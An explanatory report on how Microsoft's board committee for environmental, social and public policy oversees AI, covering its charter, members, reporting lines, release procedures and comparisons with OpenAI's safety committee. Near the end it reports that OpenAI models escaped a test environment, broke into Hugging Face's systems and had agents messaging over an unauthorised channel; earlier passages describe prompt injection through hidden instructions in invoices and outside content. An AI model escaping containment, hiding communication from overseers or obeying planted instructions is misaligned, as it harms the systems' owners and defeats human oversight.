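# Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee and its oversight of AI

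## What the committee is, who sits on it and which AI risks it covers

The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee (ESPP) is one of four standing committees of Microsoft's board of directors. It helps the board oversee the company's effects on society and the environment, along with some of its legal risks. Its subjects include artificial intelligence (AI), climate, privacy, competition law, trade and national security.

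Microsoft's directors called AI "central to the Company's long-term strategy" in the *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025). They are also responsible for overseeing its risks, and have given much of that work to the committee under the heading of responsible AI, Microsoft's name for the principles, rules and reviews meant to keep its AI systems safe, fair, secure and accountable.

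### How a board oversees a company

The shareholders who own a listed company elect a board of directors. The board appoints a chief executive, who runs the business with other executives, together known as the management. At Microsoft, every director faces election each year and needs a majority of the votes cast.

Management decides which AI products to build, writes the rules for testing them, hires the testers and picks a release date. Directors oversee this work. They meet a few times a year, and many of them run other companies. They ask management what it is doing, question the answers, approve or refuse its largest plans and, as a last resort, replace the chief executive. A director who oversees AI risk would want to know whether Microsoft has a sound procedure for testing a model and whether its staff follow it, but would not run the tests.

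Microsoft says its governance framework is meant to let the board review the business and "make decisions independent of management". Satya Nadella is both the board's chairman and the company's chief executive, which works against that independence. However, 11 of the 12 board candidates in 2025 were independent directors, meaning the board had found no relationship with the company that would interfere with their judgment. One of them, Sandra Peterson, was lead independent director. According to Microsoft's investor page *Board Committees*, only independent directors serve on the four standing committees, and Nadella sits on none of them.

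A board committee is a small group of directors who study one set of subjects more closely than the full board has time to. Besides ESPP, Microsoft's board has three committees: the Audit Committee, which oversees the accounts and the outside auditor; the Compensation Committee, which deals with executive pay; and the Governance and Nominating Committee, which oversees the make-up of the board itself. Nasdaq, where Microsoft's shares are listed, requires an audit committee and a compensation committee but not a public policy committee. The board chose to have ESPP and could change its duties or close it.

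The board sets each committee's duties and powers in a charter. Every autumn, before the annual meeting, Microsoft sends shareholders a proxy statement describing the board, executive pay and the matters up for a vote. In 2025 those matters included six shareholder proposals, three with AI in their titles, and the board recommended voting against all six. One of them, on human rights, has returned for the meeting of 8 December 2026. Its backers are asking Microsoft to report on how well its checks work and whether customers are misusing its AI and cloud services to commit abuses, as Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) explains.

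US securities rules also require a company to explain in its proxy statement how its board oversees risk. Microsoft does not publish its committees' minutes, so this annual explanation is the fullest public account of which directors are responsible for what.

### The committee's history and charter

Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee used to be called the Regulatory and Public Policy Committee. An environmental report that Microsoft issued around 2021 uses the old name and the October 2025 proxy statement uses the current one, so the name changed sometime between the two. *Our commitment*, a Microsoft web page about the company's dealings with governments, also uses the current name.

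The committee had environmental duties before its name changed. In another environmental report from the period of the old name, Microsoft explained that the Regulatory and Public Policy Committee's charter made it responsible for guiding management on environmental matters, including climate policy. The committee then met three times a year, and its agenda included the company's environmental commitments, climate and renewable energy purchases. Neither report gives the date when AI was added to the charter. The committee's name is a poor guide to its remit, which now includes AI even though the name doesn't mention technology.

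Microsoft classes responsible AI as an environmental, social and governance issue, which helps to explain why AI went to this committee and not to a new one. *Reporting governance and approach*, a Microsoft page on corporate responsibility, lists the issues of this kind that the company thinks matter most to its stakeholders. Responsible AI is on the list twice, as an issue of its own and as part of ethics and integrity. The directors used the same classification in the 2024 proxy statement, *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, where they gave the company's first Responsible AI Transparency Report as an example of better reporting on environmental and social matters.

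The same corporate responsibility page quotes the part of the charter that defines the committee's purpose. The committee assists the board in overseeing Microsoft's "policies and programs and related risks" in three areas:

- the environment
- what technology does to society and public policy, where the charter names responsible AI, privacy and digital safety
- the company's legal and regulatory position on competition, trade and national security

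The word "assisting" leaves final responsibility with the full board. The scope of the oversight is also fairly general, covering policies, programmes and the risks connected with them, without mentioning particular models or product launches. A committee with this purpose would review the rules that Microsoft applies to its AI systems, and could examine one system to test those rules, but the clause doesn't require the committee to approve each system. Microsoft describes the work in similar terms on its investor pages, where the committee "works with management to review our policies, programs, and performance". Including performance is useful because staff may ignore a policy that is good on paper.

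Responsible AI is also one item among seven in the purpose clause. Cybersecurity is not among them, although privacy and digital safety are.

A charter can matter as much for the powers it grants as for the subjects it lists. The right to hire outside lawyers or technical experts, for example, lets directors check what management tells them. US rules guarantee that right to audit and compensation committees, but a public policy committee has it only if the board grants it.

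### How the board divides AI risk

Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement sets out which directors handle which part of AI. The charter's purpose clause does not settle this, because AI also affects strategy, security and the company's general handling of risk. The 2025 statement was Microsoft's latest account of the division until the company filed its next proxy statement on 21 October 2026.

Under the 2025 division of oversight, the full board kept responsibility for AI strategy and cybersecurity. ESPP assisted the board with AI governance and regulation, responsible AI policy, digital safety, and the misuse of Microsoft's services. The Audit Committee oversaw the company-wide process by which executives identify, rank and track the main risks to the business.

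To illustrate the division, suppose Microsoft plans to sell a new AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with little human help. The agent reads a firm's email, matches invoices to orders and pays suppliers.

The full board would consider the agent as a matter of strategy, asking whether Microsoft should move into agents that handle money, how much to invest and what would happen to the company's older products. It would also ask about cybersecurity, for instance whether a criminal who broke into the agent could reach the customer's bank account.

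ESPP would ask different questions. Do Microsoft's responsible AI rules, perhaps written for chatbots, specify when an agent must stop and get a person's approval? Which new laws apply to the agent, and in which countries? Could a customer use the agent for fraud, and how would Microsoft notice?

The Audit Committee would ask whether the company's list of major risks includes agents that make payments, whether a named executive is responsible for that risk, and whether anyone checks that the safeguards work. It would not need to judge whether the safeguards are the right ones.

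Management would ordinarily decide whether to sell the agent, and it has its own body, the Responsible AI Council, to review the responsible AI programme.

Real risks do not always fit into one of these categories. For example, a fraudster could hide an instruction in the text of an invoice, causing an AI agent to pay the wrong account. A security engineer would call this an attack, which makes it a cybersecurity matter for the full board. It is also misuse of a Microsoft service, and it raises the question of whether the responsible AI rules should have required a human check. Both of those issues belong to ESPP. The two groups of directors might each examine the problem, which would be good, or each might assume that the other has dealt with it.

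The timing of a release is probably the more important case. If a competitor is about to launch a similar agent, the argument for moving quickly concerns strategy, which the full board handles. The argument for another two months of testing may come from responsible AI policy, which is ESPP's subject. Under this division, ESPP could recommend caution but could not settle the trade-off by itself. Its members could argue for caution again at the full board, where they held five of the 12 seats in October 2025.

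The most advanced models raise a similar difficulty. The risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would fall most naturally under responsible AI policy, and so under ESPP. But whether Microsoft should build or sell models that capable at all is a strategic question, on which the committee only advises.

### Members and meetings

Penny Pritzker chaired the five-member committee in October 2025. Its members had served on the board for an average of about seven years. The table gives their main occupations at that time and the year each became a director, which may differ from the year they joined the committee.

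| Member in October 2025 | Main occupation | Director since | Other committee | Board election of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penny Pritzker (chair) | Founder and chairman, PSP Partners | 2017 | None | Standing |
| Reid Hoffman | Partner, Greylock Partners | 2017 | None | Leaving |
| Catherine MacGregor | Group chief executive, Engie | 2023 | Compensation | Standing |
| John Stanton | Founder and chairman, Trilogy Partnerships | 2014 | Audit | Standing |
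| Emma Walmsley | Chief executive, GSK | 2019 | Compensation | Leaving |

Engie is a French energy company and GSK is a British drug maker. Greylock is a venture capital firm, and Hoffman also co-founded LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft owns. Stanton was the only director on both ESPP and the Audit Committee, so only he was in a position to follow an AI risk from ESPP's policy discussion to the Audit Committee's company-wide risk process.

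The committee met four times in fiscal year 2025 (July 2024 to June 2025), up from the three times a year that Microsoft reported under the committee's old name. In the same year, the full board met six times, the Audit Committee eight, the Compensation Committee five and the Governance and Nominating Committee four. The Audit Committee's higher count partly reflects its duty to review the results that a listed company must report every quarter. The counts don't measure how long the meetings lasted or how much of them went to AI.

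The membership is now changing. The board grew to 13 in May 2026, when Carmine Di Sibio, the former head of the accounting firm EY, joined it and took seats on the Audit and Compensation committees (Microsoft, 2026). Citing the 2026 proxy statement, Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* that Hoffman and Hugh Johnston, who chairs the Audit Committee, would leave in December. Microsoft later disclosed in a supplement to the proxy statement that Walmsley had decided not to stand for re-election. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (2026) that, according to Microsoft, she had no disagreement with the company over its operations, policies or practices.

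Shareholders will vote on 11 board candidates, ten of them independent, on 8 December 2026 (Microsoft, *Annual Meeting*). The only newcomer is John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Microsoft singled out his expertise in technology (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*). Three of the 13 current directors are leaving, and Collison brings the total to 11, so Pritzker, MacGregor and Stanton must all be standing again.

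If shareholders elect all three and they keep their committee seats, ESPP will lose two of the five members it had in October 2025 at a single meeting. The Audit Committee, which oversees the wider risk process, will need a new chair at the same time. The board can fill the gaps with any independent director, including Collison, but it might not do so immediately. In 2025, it planned to consider committee seats for that year's new candidate, John David Rainey of Walmart, only if shareholders elected him.

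## How information about AI reaches the committee and who decides on releases

Whoever sits on the committee after December will probably depend on Microsoft's managers for most of what they learn about the company's AI. Those managers oversee thousands of product reviews a year and have to choose what to pass on. The company describes this work in the Responsible AI Transparency Reports it published in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

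### From the product team to the board

The fullest description of the reporting line is in Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Combined with the other two reports, it gives this sequence:

1. A product team builds an AI system, assesses its risks and adds safeguards.
2. A responsible AI champion, an employee from the same part of the company with extra training in Microsoft's AI rules, helps the team follow them.
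3. A division lead runs the process for the whole division and keeps a corporate vice president informed.
4. The corporate vice president is accountable for how well the group follows the rules, and sits on the Responsible AI Council.
5. The Responsible AI Council meets every quarter to review progress across the company. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead it together.
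6. Responsible AI leaders report to the committee.
7. The committee assists the full board.

Despite his title, Smith is not a director, and neither is Scott, so everyone up to step 6 belongs to management. The lower steps involve many people. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the company had more than 140 champions, and more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time.

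The Office of Responsible AI works alongside this reporting line. Microsoft says the office sets company-wide rules, helps staff and customers apply them, reviews sensitive cases, and helps shape new laws. Product teams take difficult cases to the office's reviewers, while general progress reports go up through the division leads and vice presidents.

These two kinds of information could leave directors with very different impressions. Directors might read in a progress report that 99% of employees had completed the company's ethics course, which includes responsible AI. That figure is accurate, but they would learn nothing from it about the product that most worried the reviewers.

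AI questions can also reach the board without going through the committee. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that executive support for responsible AI starts with Satya Nadella, who as the board's chairman can raise an AI question directly with the other directors. In describing its AI governance, Microsoft does not explain how or when the committee tells the other directors what it has heard.

### Following one case upward

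A Sensitive Uses review is Microsoft's internal review of AI uses that could seriously affect a person's life opportunities, safety or human rights. Employees must report such uses to the Office of Responsible AI. In its 2024 report, Microsoft traced one such case from an early stage. The case was Copilot for Security, which helps security staff investigate cyberattacks.

The product team carried out an impact assessment with its responsible AI champion and concluded that the product might qualify for review. It submitted the case early in development, and the Sensitive Uses team confirmed that the criteria applied. The reviewers, the champion and the product team then worked out the main risks together. One was that security analysts could come across offensive material or malicious code in their work. The product team let analysts control when they saw such material by showing it on request.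 It also changed the product's messages to discourage users from relying on it too much, and dealt with new problems every week as it released the product in phases.

Microsoft's account ends there, between steps 2 and 3 of the reporting line. It does not mention a division lead, a vice president, the Council or the committee, or name who approved the release. Microsoft also did not say whether the case went to its Sensitive Uses Panel, a group of specialists in fields such as human rights and privacy for cases with an especially high impact.

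A more recent example is Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars inside a customer's Microsoft 365 account. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the agent qualified for a Sensitive Uses review because it can act for the user. The reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems, identified hidden instructions in outside content as one of the main risks. The product team tested for this and required the user's approval for sensitive actions. Microsoft released the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June, but again did not name anyone who approved either release.

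The case studies are mainly about engineering, so the committee may have discussed these products without Microsoft mentioning it. But the case studies do not show that any case must go to the committee.

An older version of the process had a clearer route to top management. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes three facial recognition cases that a champion sent to a working group of the Aether Committee, an internal advisory body on AI and ethics. Difficult cases could go from there to the full Aether Committee, which advised the Senior Leadership Team. The senior executives on that team decided the novel, high-impact cases. Horvitz's *Presentation (2018) on Aether Committee, with slide* also describes Aether sharing case summaries with senior executives when a case raised new questions.

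Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft refused a California police department's request for real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. The Sensitive Uses review process helped form the company's view that society and lawmakers needed to address the technology first. A director would learn more from a list of such refusals and of narrowly approved requests than from the total number of reviews.

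### What Microsoft has written about the link to the board

Microsoft has described the committee's part differently in each of the three transparency reports.

| Report | The committee's part | Who brings the information |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | It "provides oversight and guidance" on responsible AI policies and programmes | Not stated |
| 2025 | The board hears regularly about progress through the committee, and guidance "is solicited" | Not stated |
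| 2026 | Responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with the board through the committee "to enable visibility into progress" | "Responsible AI leaders" |

The descriptions seem to give the committee less to do each year. In the 2024 description, it guided the programme. In the 2025 description, management asked it for guidance, but Microsoft did not say whether the committee gave any or whether management followed it. The 2026 description no longer used the word "guidance", and the directors' role was to see what management was doing.

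This is a reason to ask Microsoft whether the committee's role has changed, but weak evidence that it has. The committee's charter sets its duties, and the October 2025 proxy statement, which Microsoft issued between the second and third reports, still included responsible AI policy among them. The staff who wrote the 2026 report may just have preferred different wording.

Microsoft also added in 2026 that the meetings help bring responsible AI into "broader strategic and risk discussions". If that happens, the committee's work could influence the full board's decisions on AI strategy, which would matter more than another progress report. But Microsoft gives no example of such a discussion, and "regularly" could mean every meeting or once a year. The committee's minutes would resolve most of this uncertainty.

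### How much work lies below the committee

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. More than 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or other systems that act with some independence, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers.

The number of cases has grown quickly. Microsoft received 300 Sensitive Uses submissions in 2023 and counted just over 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024. Part of the increase may come from wider rules on what staff must submit, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Microsoft's products have become riskier.

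If the committee met four times in fiscal year 2026, as it did the year before, there would have been about 110 Sensitive Uses cases and 600 product reviews between meetings. Five directors could not examine them all. They need someone to choose the few most important cases, and a rule for choosing them. Otherwise, the managers whose work the committee oversees also decide which of their problems it hears about.

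Microsoft does not publish such a rule. It also does not say how often AI is on the committee's agenda, or give an example of a policy, product or release that changed because of the committee. The review totals do not show how many cases reviewers refused, delayed or sent to a more senior person.

Incidents raise the same problem. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In one incident Microsoft describes, outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault. A committee responsible for digital safety would probably want to know about this, at least afterwards, but Microsoft does not say whether the committee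 was told.

Management probably has the data it needs to keep directors well informed. Microsoft's internal tools combine risk assessments, test results and incident records so that "product, governance, and leadership teams" can follow trends. The company also hired ten outside firms with general expertise in AI risk, and worked with eight firms and government institutes on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft describes these testers' work with its staff but does not mention any contact with directors. Direct briefings from the testers would give the committee a source of information besides management.

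### Who decides to release a high-risk model

Microsoft has a separate procedure for its most advanced models. It published the first version as the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), following voluntary commitments that it and fifteen other AI organisations had made in May 2024. The framework initially covered three dangerous capabilities: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping to carry out serious cyberattacks; and doing expert-level work, including AI research, without human help.

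Staff first run general tests of abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. A model that performs at the frontier then goes through a deeper assessment, which rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. For example, a model would rate high if it gave someone with a general science education meaningful help in making and delivering a known biological weapon.

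Microsoft can release a model with ordinary safeguards if its risk is rated low or medium. A model rated high or critical gets further review and stronger protections, and staff then test it again. Its rating must fall to low or medium before release. If Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment, but it does not say who would order the pause.

Staff then send the results to the "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, with a recommendation to release the model. They must argue that:

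- the safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium
- the model's added benefits outweigh the risk that remains
- customers can use the model safely with the safeguards and instructions provided

The Executive Officers, "or their delegates", make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to find out what the model could do. Microsoft does not name these officers. Smith and Scott are the obvious candidates because they lead the Responsible AI Council. The framework sets no minimum rank for a delegate, so either could apparently pass the decision to someone more junior.

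Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps this arrangement. Both versions make the framework subject to "independent internal audit and board oversight", without naming the committee or explaining what the oversight involves. Neither requires management to get the directors' approval for a release or to notify them of one.

Suppose a new model is rated high for cyberattacks. Engineers add safeguards, a second assessment lowers the rating to medium, and an executive approves the release the following week. The committee might not meet for another two months. By then, customers would be using the model, and the directors could only review the decision afterward. They might not know to review it, because the framework would not require anyone to tell them about the original rating.

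Microsoft could leave release decisions with executives and still require them to tell the committee about every model that was first rated high or critical. That would probably add only a few items a year to the committee's agenda.

In the 2026 update, Microsoft also added two dangerous capabilities, loss of human control and harmful manipulation, but was still working out how to test for them and how much risk to accept. It now reviews the framework at least once a year, where it had promised a review every six months. It repeats the deeper assessment when a model's risks change materially, instead of every six months. The Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, reviews changes to Microsoft's practices before the company adopts them. The update is stricter in one respect, as it requires Microsoft to publish any material revision within 30 days.

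The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops and other companies' models that it substantially retrains. Much of Microsoft's AI business has relied on models from OpenAI. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) explained that a Deployment Safety Board run by the two companies reviewed OpenAI's frontier models, including GPT-4, before their first release. This board was not part of Microsoft's board of directors. Microsoft then carried out its own safety review of each product that used one of these models.

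### Whether employees' concerns reach directors

An employee who thinks executives released a model too early may want to tell someone who does not work for those executives. Independent directors would be a natural choice.

In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft wrote that it had updated its whistleblower policy and process over the previous year, partly to deal with concerns about AI. It wanted employees to feel more confident about reporting problems. It did not say what had changed, how many AI concerns employees had raised, or who received them.

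Under Microsoft's 2026 framework, employees can report concerns about frontier models, or about AI governance in general, through the company's existing internal channels. They can report anonymously, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation. The 2025 version offered the same protections. According to Microsoft's 2025 transparency report, expert teams assess employees' reports of possible AI incidents. If a report is serious enough, specialists coordinate the response and look for the cause.

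This process seems well suited to a technical fault, such as a chatbot that reveals private data, but less suited to a complaint about the executives themselves. None of these descriptions lists the committee or any director as a recipient of reports. Microsoft may pass serious AI concerns to directors in practice, and the law may require more than the company describes, but an employee could not tell from these documents whether a complaint about a release would go higher than the people who approved it.

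## How to test the committee's design

A committee can be well informed and still be weak. Its members also need a clear job, enough time to do it, the freedom to disagree with management and some way to change what the company does. Four questions test this, at Microsoft or anywhere else:

1. Is the committee's duty specific?
2. Do its members have the time and expertise to carry it out?
3. Are they independent of management and of the AI business?
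4. Can they stop or delay anything?

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) takes much the same approach, dividing the design of an AI oversight body into choices about its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decisions and resources. It sets out options for each choice instead of recommending one design, and treats whether the body's decisions should bind the company as a separate choice.

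Board committees with a duty to oversee AI are fairly new. The accounting firm EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) found that about 40% of the large US companies it studied had assigned AI oversight to at least one board committee, up from 11% a year earlier. Microsoft is in that group, but a company can qualify just by adding "artificial intelligence" to a committee's list of duties.

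### Is the duty specific?

Microsoft's directors have stated clearly what the committee oversees but not what it must do. According to Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, the committee gives "oversight and guidance" on responsible AI and receives "regular updates" from management. The updates concern Microsoft's ability to build and use AI responsibly and in line with customers' expectations and the law. A committee could meet that description by hearing one presentation a year.

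A specific duty would be one that an outsider could check. For example, the board could require the committee to approve any change to the Frontier Governance Framework.

Microsoft's directors have been more specific about cybersecurity, which the full board oversees. They schedule reviews at least once a quarter, and Microsoft lists what they discuss, including the progress of security projects, the results of simulated break-ins and recent incidents at other companies. Management could give the committee the same kinds of information about AI, such as the AI Red Team's results and other developers' incidents, but Microsoft has not published a similar list or a minimum frequency for AI reviews.

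Some of this difference may lie in what Microsoft discloses rather than in what its directors do. US securities rules require listed companies to describe their board's oversight of cybersecurity in the annual report, but include no matching requirement for AI. Microsoft's directors have also had a strong reason to pay attention to security. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, investigated a Chinese group's theft of officials' email from Microsoft's systems. The panel judged the company's security culture inadequate and urged Microsoft's board to focus on it directly.

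The vague wording matters more because the Audit Committee, which assesses management's steps to control significant risks, does not cover risks that the board has kept for itself or assigned to another committee. Responsible AI is one of the assigned subjects. If ESPP does not ask whether the AI safeguards work, the Audit Committee could reasonably assume that the question is not its job.

### Do the members have enough time and expertise?

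The committee's remit covers 12 subjects: climate and the environment, competition, privacy, national security, trade, digital safety, responsible AI, accessibility, human rights, responsible sourcing, lobbying and political spending, and the company's positions on public policy. It also shares oversight of datacenter supply chains with the Audit Committee.

Microsoft does not publish the length of its committee meetings. The table uses three hypothetical lengths to show how much time the committee would spend on AI in a year with four meetings.

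| Assumed length of each meeting | Equal time for all 12 subjects | A quarter of the time for AI | Half of the time for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 40 minutes a year | 2 hours a year | 4 hours a year |
| 3 hours | 1 hour a year | 3 hours a year | 6 hours a year |
| 4 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes a year | 4 hours a year | 8 hours a year |

The committee is unlikely to divide its time equally among its topics. Accessibility probably doesn't need a discussion at every meeting, and a session on privacy or human rights may well be about AI. Directors also read papers beforehand. But even if AI took half of every three-hour meeting, the committee would spend less than one working day a year discussing it.

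Longer ESPP meetings would be difficult to schedule because Microsoft's board and committees hold their quarterly meetings together over two days. In October 2025, two ESPP members also sat on the Compensation Committee and one on the Audit Committee, so ESPP could not meet at the same time as either without losing a member. Its members also had to attend full board meetings. An extra meeting on AI between the quarterly sessions would be easier to arrange, and the directors already hold some meetings then.

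The members' experience suits much of the remit. Penny Pritzker was US Secretary of Commerce, which is useful for trade and national security, and Catherine MacGregor runs an energy company. John Stanton built mobile phone businesses, and Emma Walmsley's career was in consumer goods and medicines. Only Reid Hoffman spent most of his career working at internet companies and investing in them. None of the five biographies mentions work on testing AI systems or on AI safety.

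Directors can learn through courses that Microsoft runs for them. The past sessions it cites as examples covered business software, its professional network and marketing.

Microsoft's board has authorized all four of its committees to hire lawyers and consultants, so ESPP could pay an outside laboratory to examine a risk assessment and report straight to the directors.

ESPP could follow the example of the Compensation Committee, which hires its own pay consultant, Pay Governance. The firm answers only to that committee and does no other work for Microsoft. Microsoft's description of ESPP mentions no such adviser. The directors therefore have an independent expert to check what management tells them about executive pay, but apparently none to check what it tells them about AI. This would be one of the easiest weaknesses to fix, since ESPP already has the authority to hire an adviser.

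### Are the members independent of management and of the AI business?

The board judges a director's independence by their ties to Microsoft. Each director completes a detailed questionnaire every year, and management reports any relationship outside the categories that the board's guidelines treat as harmless. The Governance and Nominating Committee assesses the answers, and the board makes the final decision. In 2025, the board found all five ESPP members independent. The ESPP committee also meets regularly without management present, which lets its members discuss any doubts among themselves.

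A director can pass this test and still have a lot of money in AI. Hoffman, for example, was on Microsoft's board when he co-founded Inflection AI with Mustafa Suleyman in 2022, according to Reuters. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman to run a new AI division and also hired most of Inflection's staff. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Hoffman's venture capital firm, Greylock, was an investor in Inflection.

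Hoffman's biography in the 2025 proxy statement lists Greylock, LinkedIn, PayPal and the self-driving vehicle company Aurora Innovation. It omits Inflection, Manas AI (the drug discovery company he co-founded) and his earlier seat on OpenAI's board. Securities rules mainly require disclosure of a director's principal jobs and seats at listed companies, so leaving out private companies is not necessarily a breach. But a shareholder who read only the biography would not learn about the interests most relevant to his work on the committee.

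In 2025 the board called Hoffman and 11 other people independent on the same grounds. After considering ordinary transactions, such as a director's company buying Microsoft software, it had found no relationship that would interfere with their judgment. The Inflection deal, made in the previous fiscal year, was hardly an ordinary transaction.

Directors with a conflict of interest often keep their seats. Douglas Chia, a corporate governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, told Fortune (2023) that directors usually disclose the conflict and let the board decide what to do about it.

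There is a good case for having someone like Hoffman on the committee. He had seen from the inside how AI companies raise money, hire researchers and race to release products. He could probably tell when an executive was being evasive, which a director from the energy or drug industry might find harder. A rule against any financial interest in AI would exclude many of the people who understand the business best.

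The case against him is also fairly strong. Hoffman had reason to want the AI industry to grow quickly, and the committee oversees rules that can slow it down. His former co-founder ran a division subject to those rules, so he had a tie to management as well as to the industry. The committee also oversees competition matters, and the UK's competition authority investigated the Inflection deal. In September 2024, the authority decided that the deal counted as a merger but allowed it to stand.

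Hoffman was one of five members, so his interests alone would not have made the committee biased. His presence was defensible if he left the room for anything involving Inflection or Suleyman's division. But that division builds Microsoft's own models, so the second exclusion would have removed his expertise when it was most useful. A paid adviser with no stake in AI companies could have supplied much of the same knowledge.

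The problem will largely go away when Hoffman leaves the board on 8 December 2026. GeekWire reported that he told Satya Nadella he wanted to concentrate on Manas AI. The startup has raised more than $50 million, according to The Next Web's *Reid Hoffman leaves Microsoft’s board to go ‘founder mode’* (2026). Microsoft said he had no disagreement with its executives over policy or operations.

A smaller version of the same question could soon arise with John Collison. Microsoft classes him as independent, but his company, Stripe, helps run Copilot Checkout, which lets people buy goods inside Microsoft's AI assistant. Constantin reported that Stripe is also building payment systems for AI agents. If Collison joined ESPP, he would bring useful knowledge of how agents handle money, but he would also oversee the rules for products his company may profit from.

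### Can the committee stop or delay anything?

Nothing Microsoft has published gives the committee the power to delay a model release against management's wishes. The committee can oversee, review, guide and give feedback, while executives approve releases. To impose such a delay, its members would have to persuade the full board.

Microsoft's directors can stop a release if they learn about it in time and most of them agree, because the board can give the chief executive an instruction or replace him. Sandra Peterson, the lead independent director, has final authority over the board's agenda and can call a meeting of the independent directors at any time. Those directors hold all but one of the seats.

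OpenAI has given a board committee more direct power. When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight body in 2024, it said that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed the safety concerns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel with the authority to halt releases.

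The committee still had that authority in September 2026, according to a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. It is now a committee of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it can require safety measures, including halting a release. OpenAI's directors must consider only the organisation's mission, not its investors' profits, when they make safety and security decisions, whereas Microsoft's directors have no such instruction.

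Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that OpenAI's committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed models many other times. He said the company had not resisted. The informal delays may be the more useful precedent for Microsoft, because a committee that has to finish its review before a release can delay the release just by asking a good question.

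However, the same committee's experience shows that a veto helps little when directors do not know what is happening. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. About 700 AI agents took part. Agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the break-in. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. It also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff.

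The attack happened during internal testing, before any release. A power limited to release decisions would not have covered it, even with perfect information.

OpenAI's committee is not entirely separate from the business it oversees, either. Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had not yet appointed the second such director that the agreements require. The committee's advantages over Microsoft's are a narrower subject, a specialist chair and the power to say no.

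### The case for the present design

Microsoft could defend its arrangement on several grounds. The full board has kept responsibility for AI strategy, so the largest decisions go to every director rather than a group of five. If ESPP had a veto, the other directors might stop treating AI safety as their responsibility. The committee's wide remit can also be an advantage, because a single AI product may raise questions about privacy, human rights and national security, which the same directors can consider together.

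The better argument is that directors should not run product reviews. They work part-time, and most could not judge a test of a model's hacking ability. If they approved each release, they would share responsibility for it and later have to oversee their own decision. If executives make the decision instead, directors can hold them to account for it.

This argument is convincing against asking the committee to approve every product, but much weaker against telling the committee about the few most dangerous models or letting it hold a release for two weeks while the full board decides. Neither would require directors to run a test. A short hold would leave the final decision with the directors who oversee strategy, and Peterson could call a meeting so that they could decide quickly.

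### What outside rules require of directors

The most direct outside standard is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers models that could cause very large-scale harm. Companies that sign it must define who is responsible for these risks at every level, including the body that supervises management. They can do this, for example, by assigning oversight to a specific board committee. They must also give the people responsible the staff, money and information they need.

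Microsoft has signed the Code, which helps companies follow the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act is binding law for any Microsoft model within its scope. ESPP probably meets the Code's requirement for a named committee. Whether it meets the requirement for adequate resources is harder to judge without knowing how long the committee meets or whether it has ever hired an adviser. The Code does not require directors to approve releases.

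California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Microsoft easily exceeds the revenue threshold, so whether these duties apply to it depends on how much computation it has used to train its own models. A company that qualifies must publish a safety framework, describe the internal governance that puts it into practice, review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. Microsoft's 2026 framework sets the same two deadlines, which suggests that the company was preparing to comply.

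SB 53 could change what directors hear about AI, though it does not require a board committee for it. A company subject to the law's strictest duties must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously. It must share those reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If Microsoft is subject to these duties, its directors should learn of some complaints that an employee reading its published descriptions of the reporting process would not expect to reach them. The board would still have to decide whether ESPP or another group of directors follows up on them.

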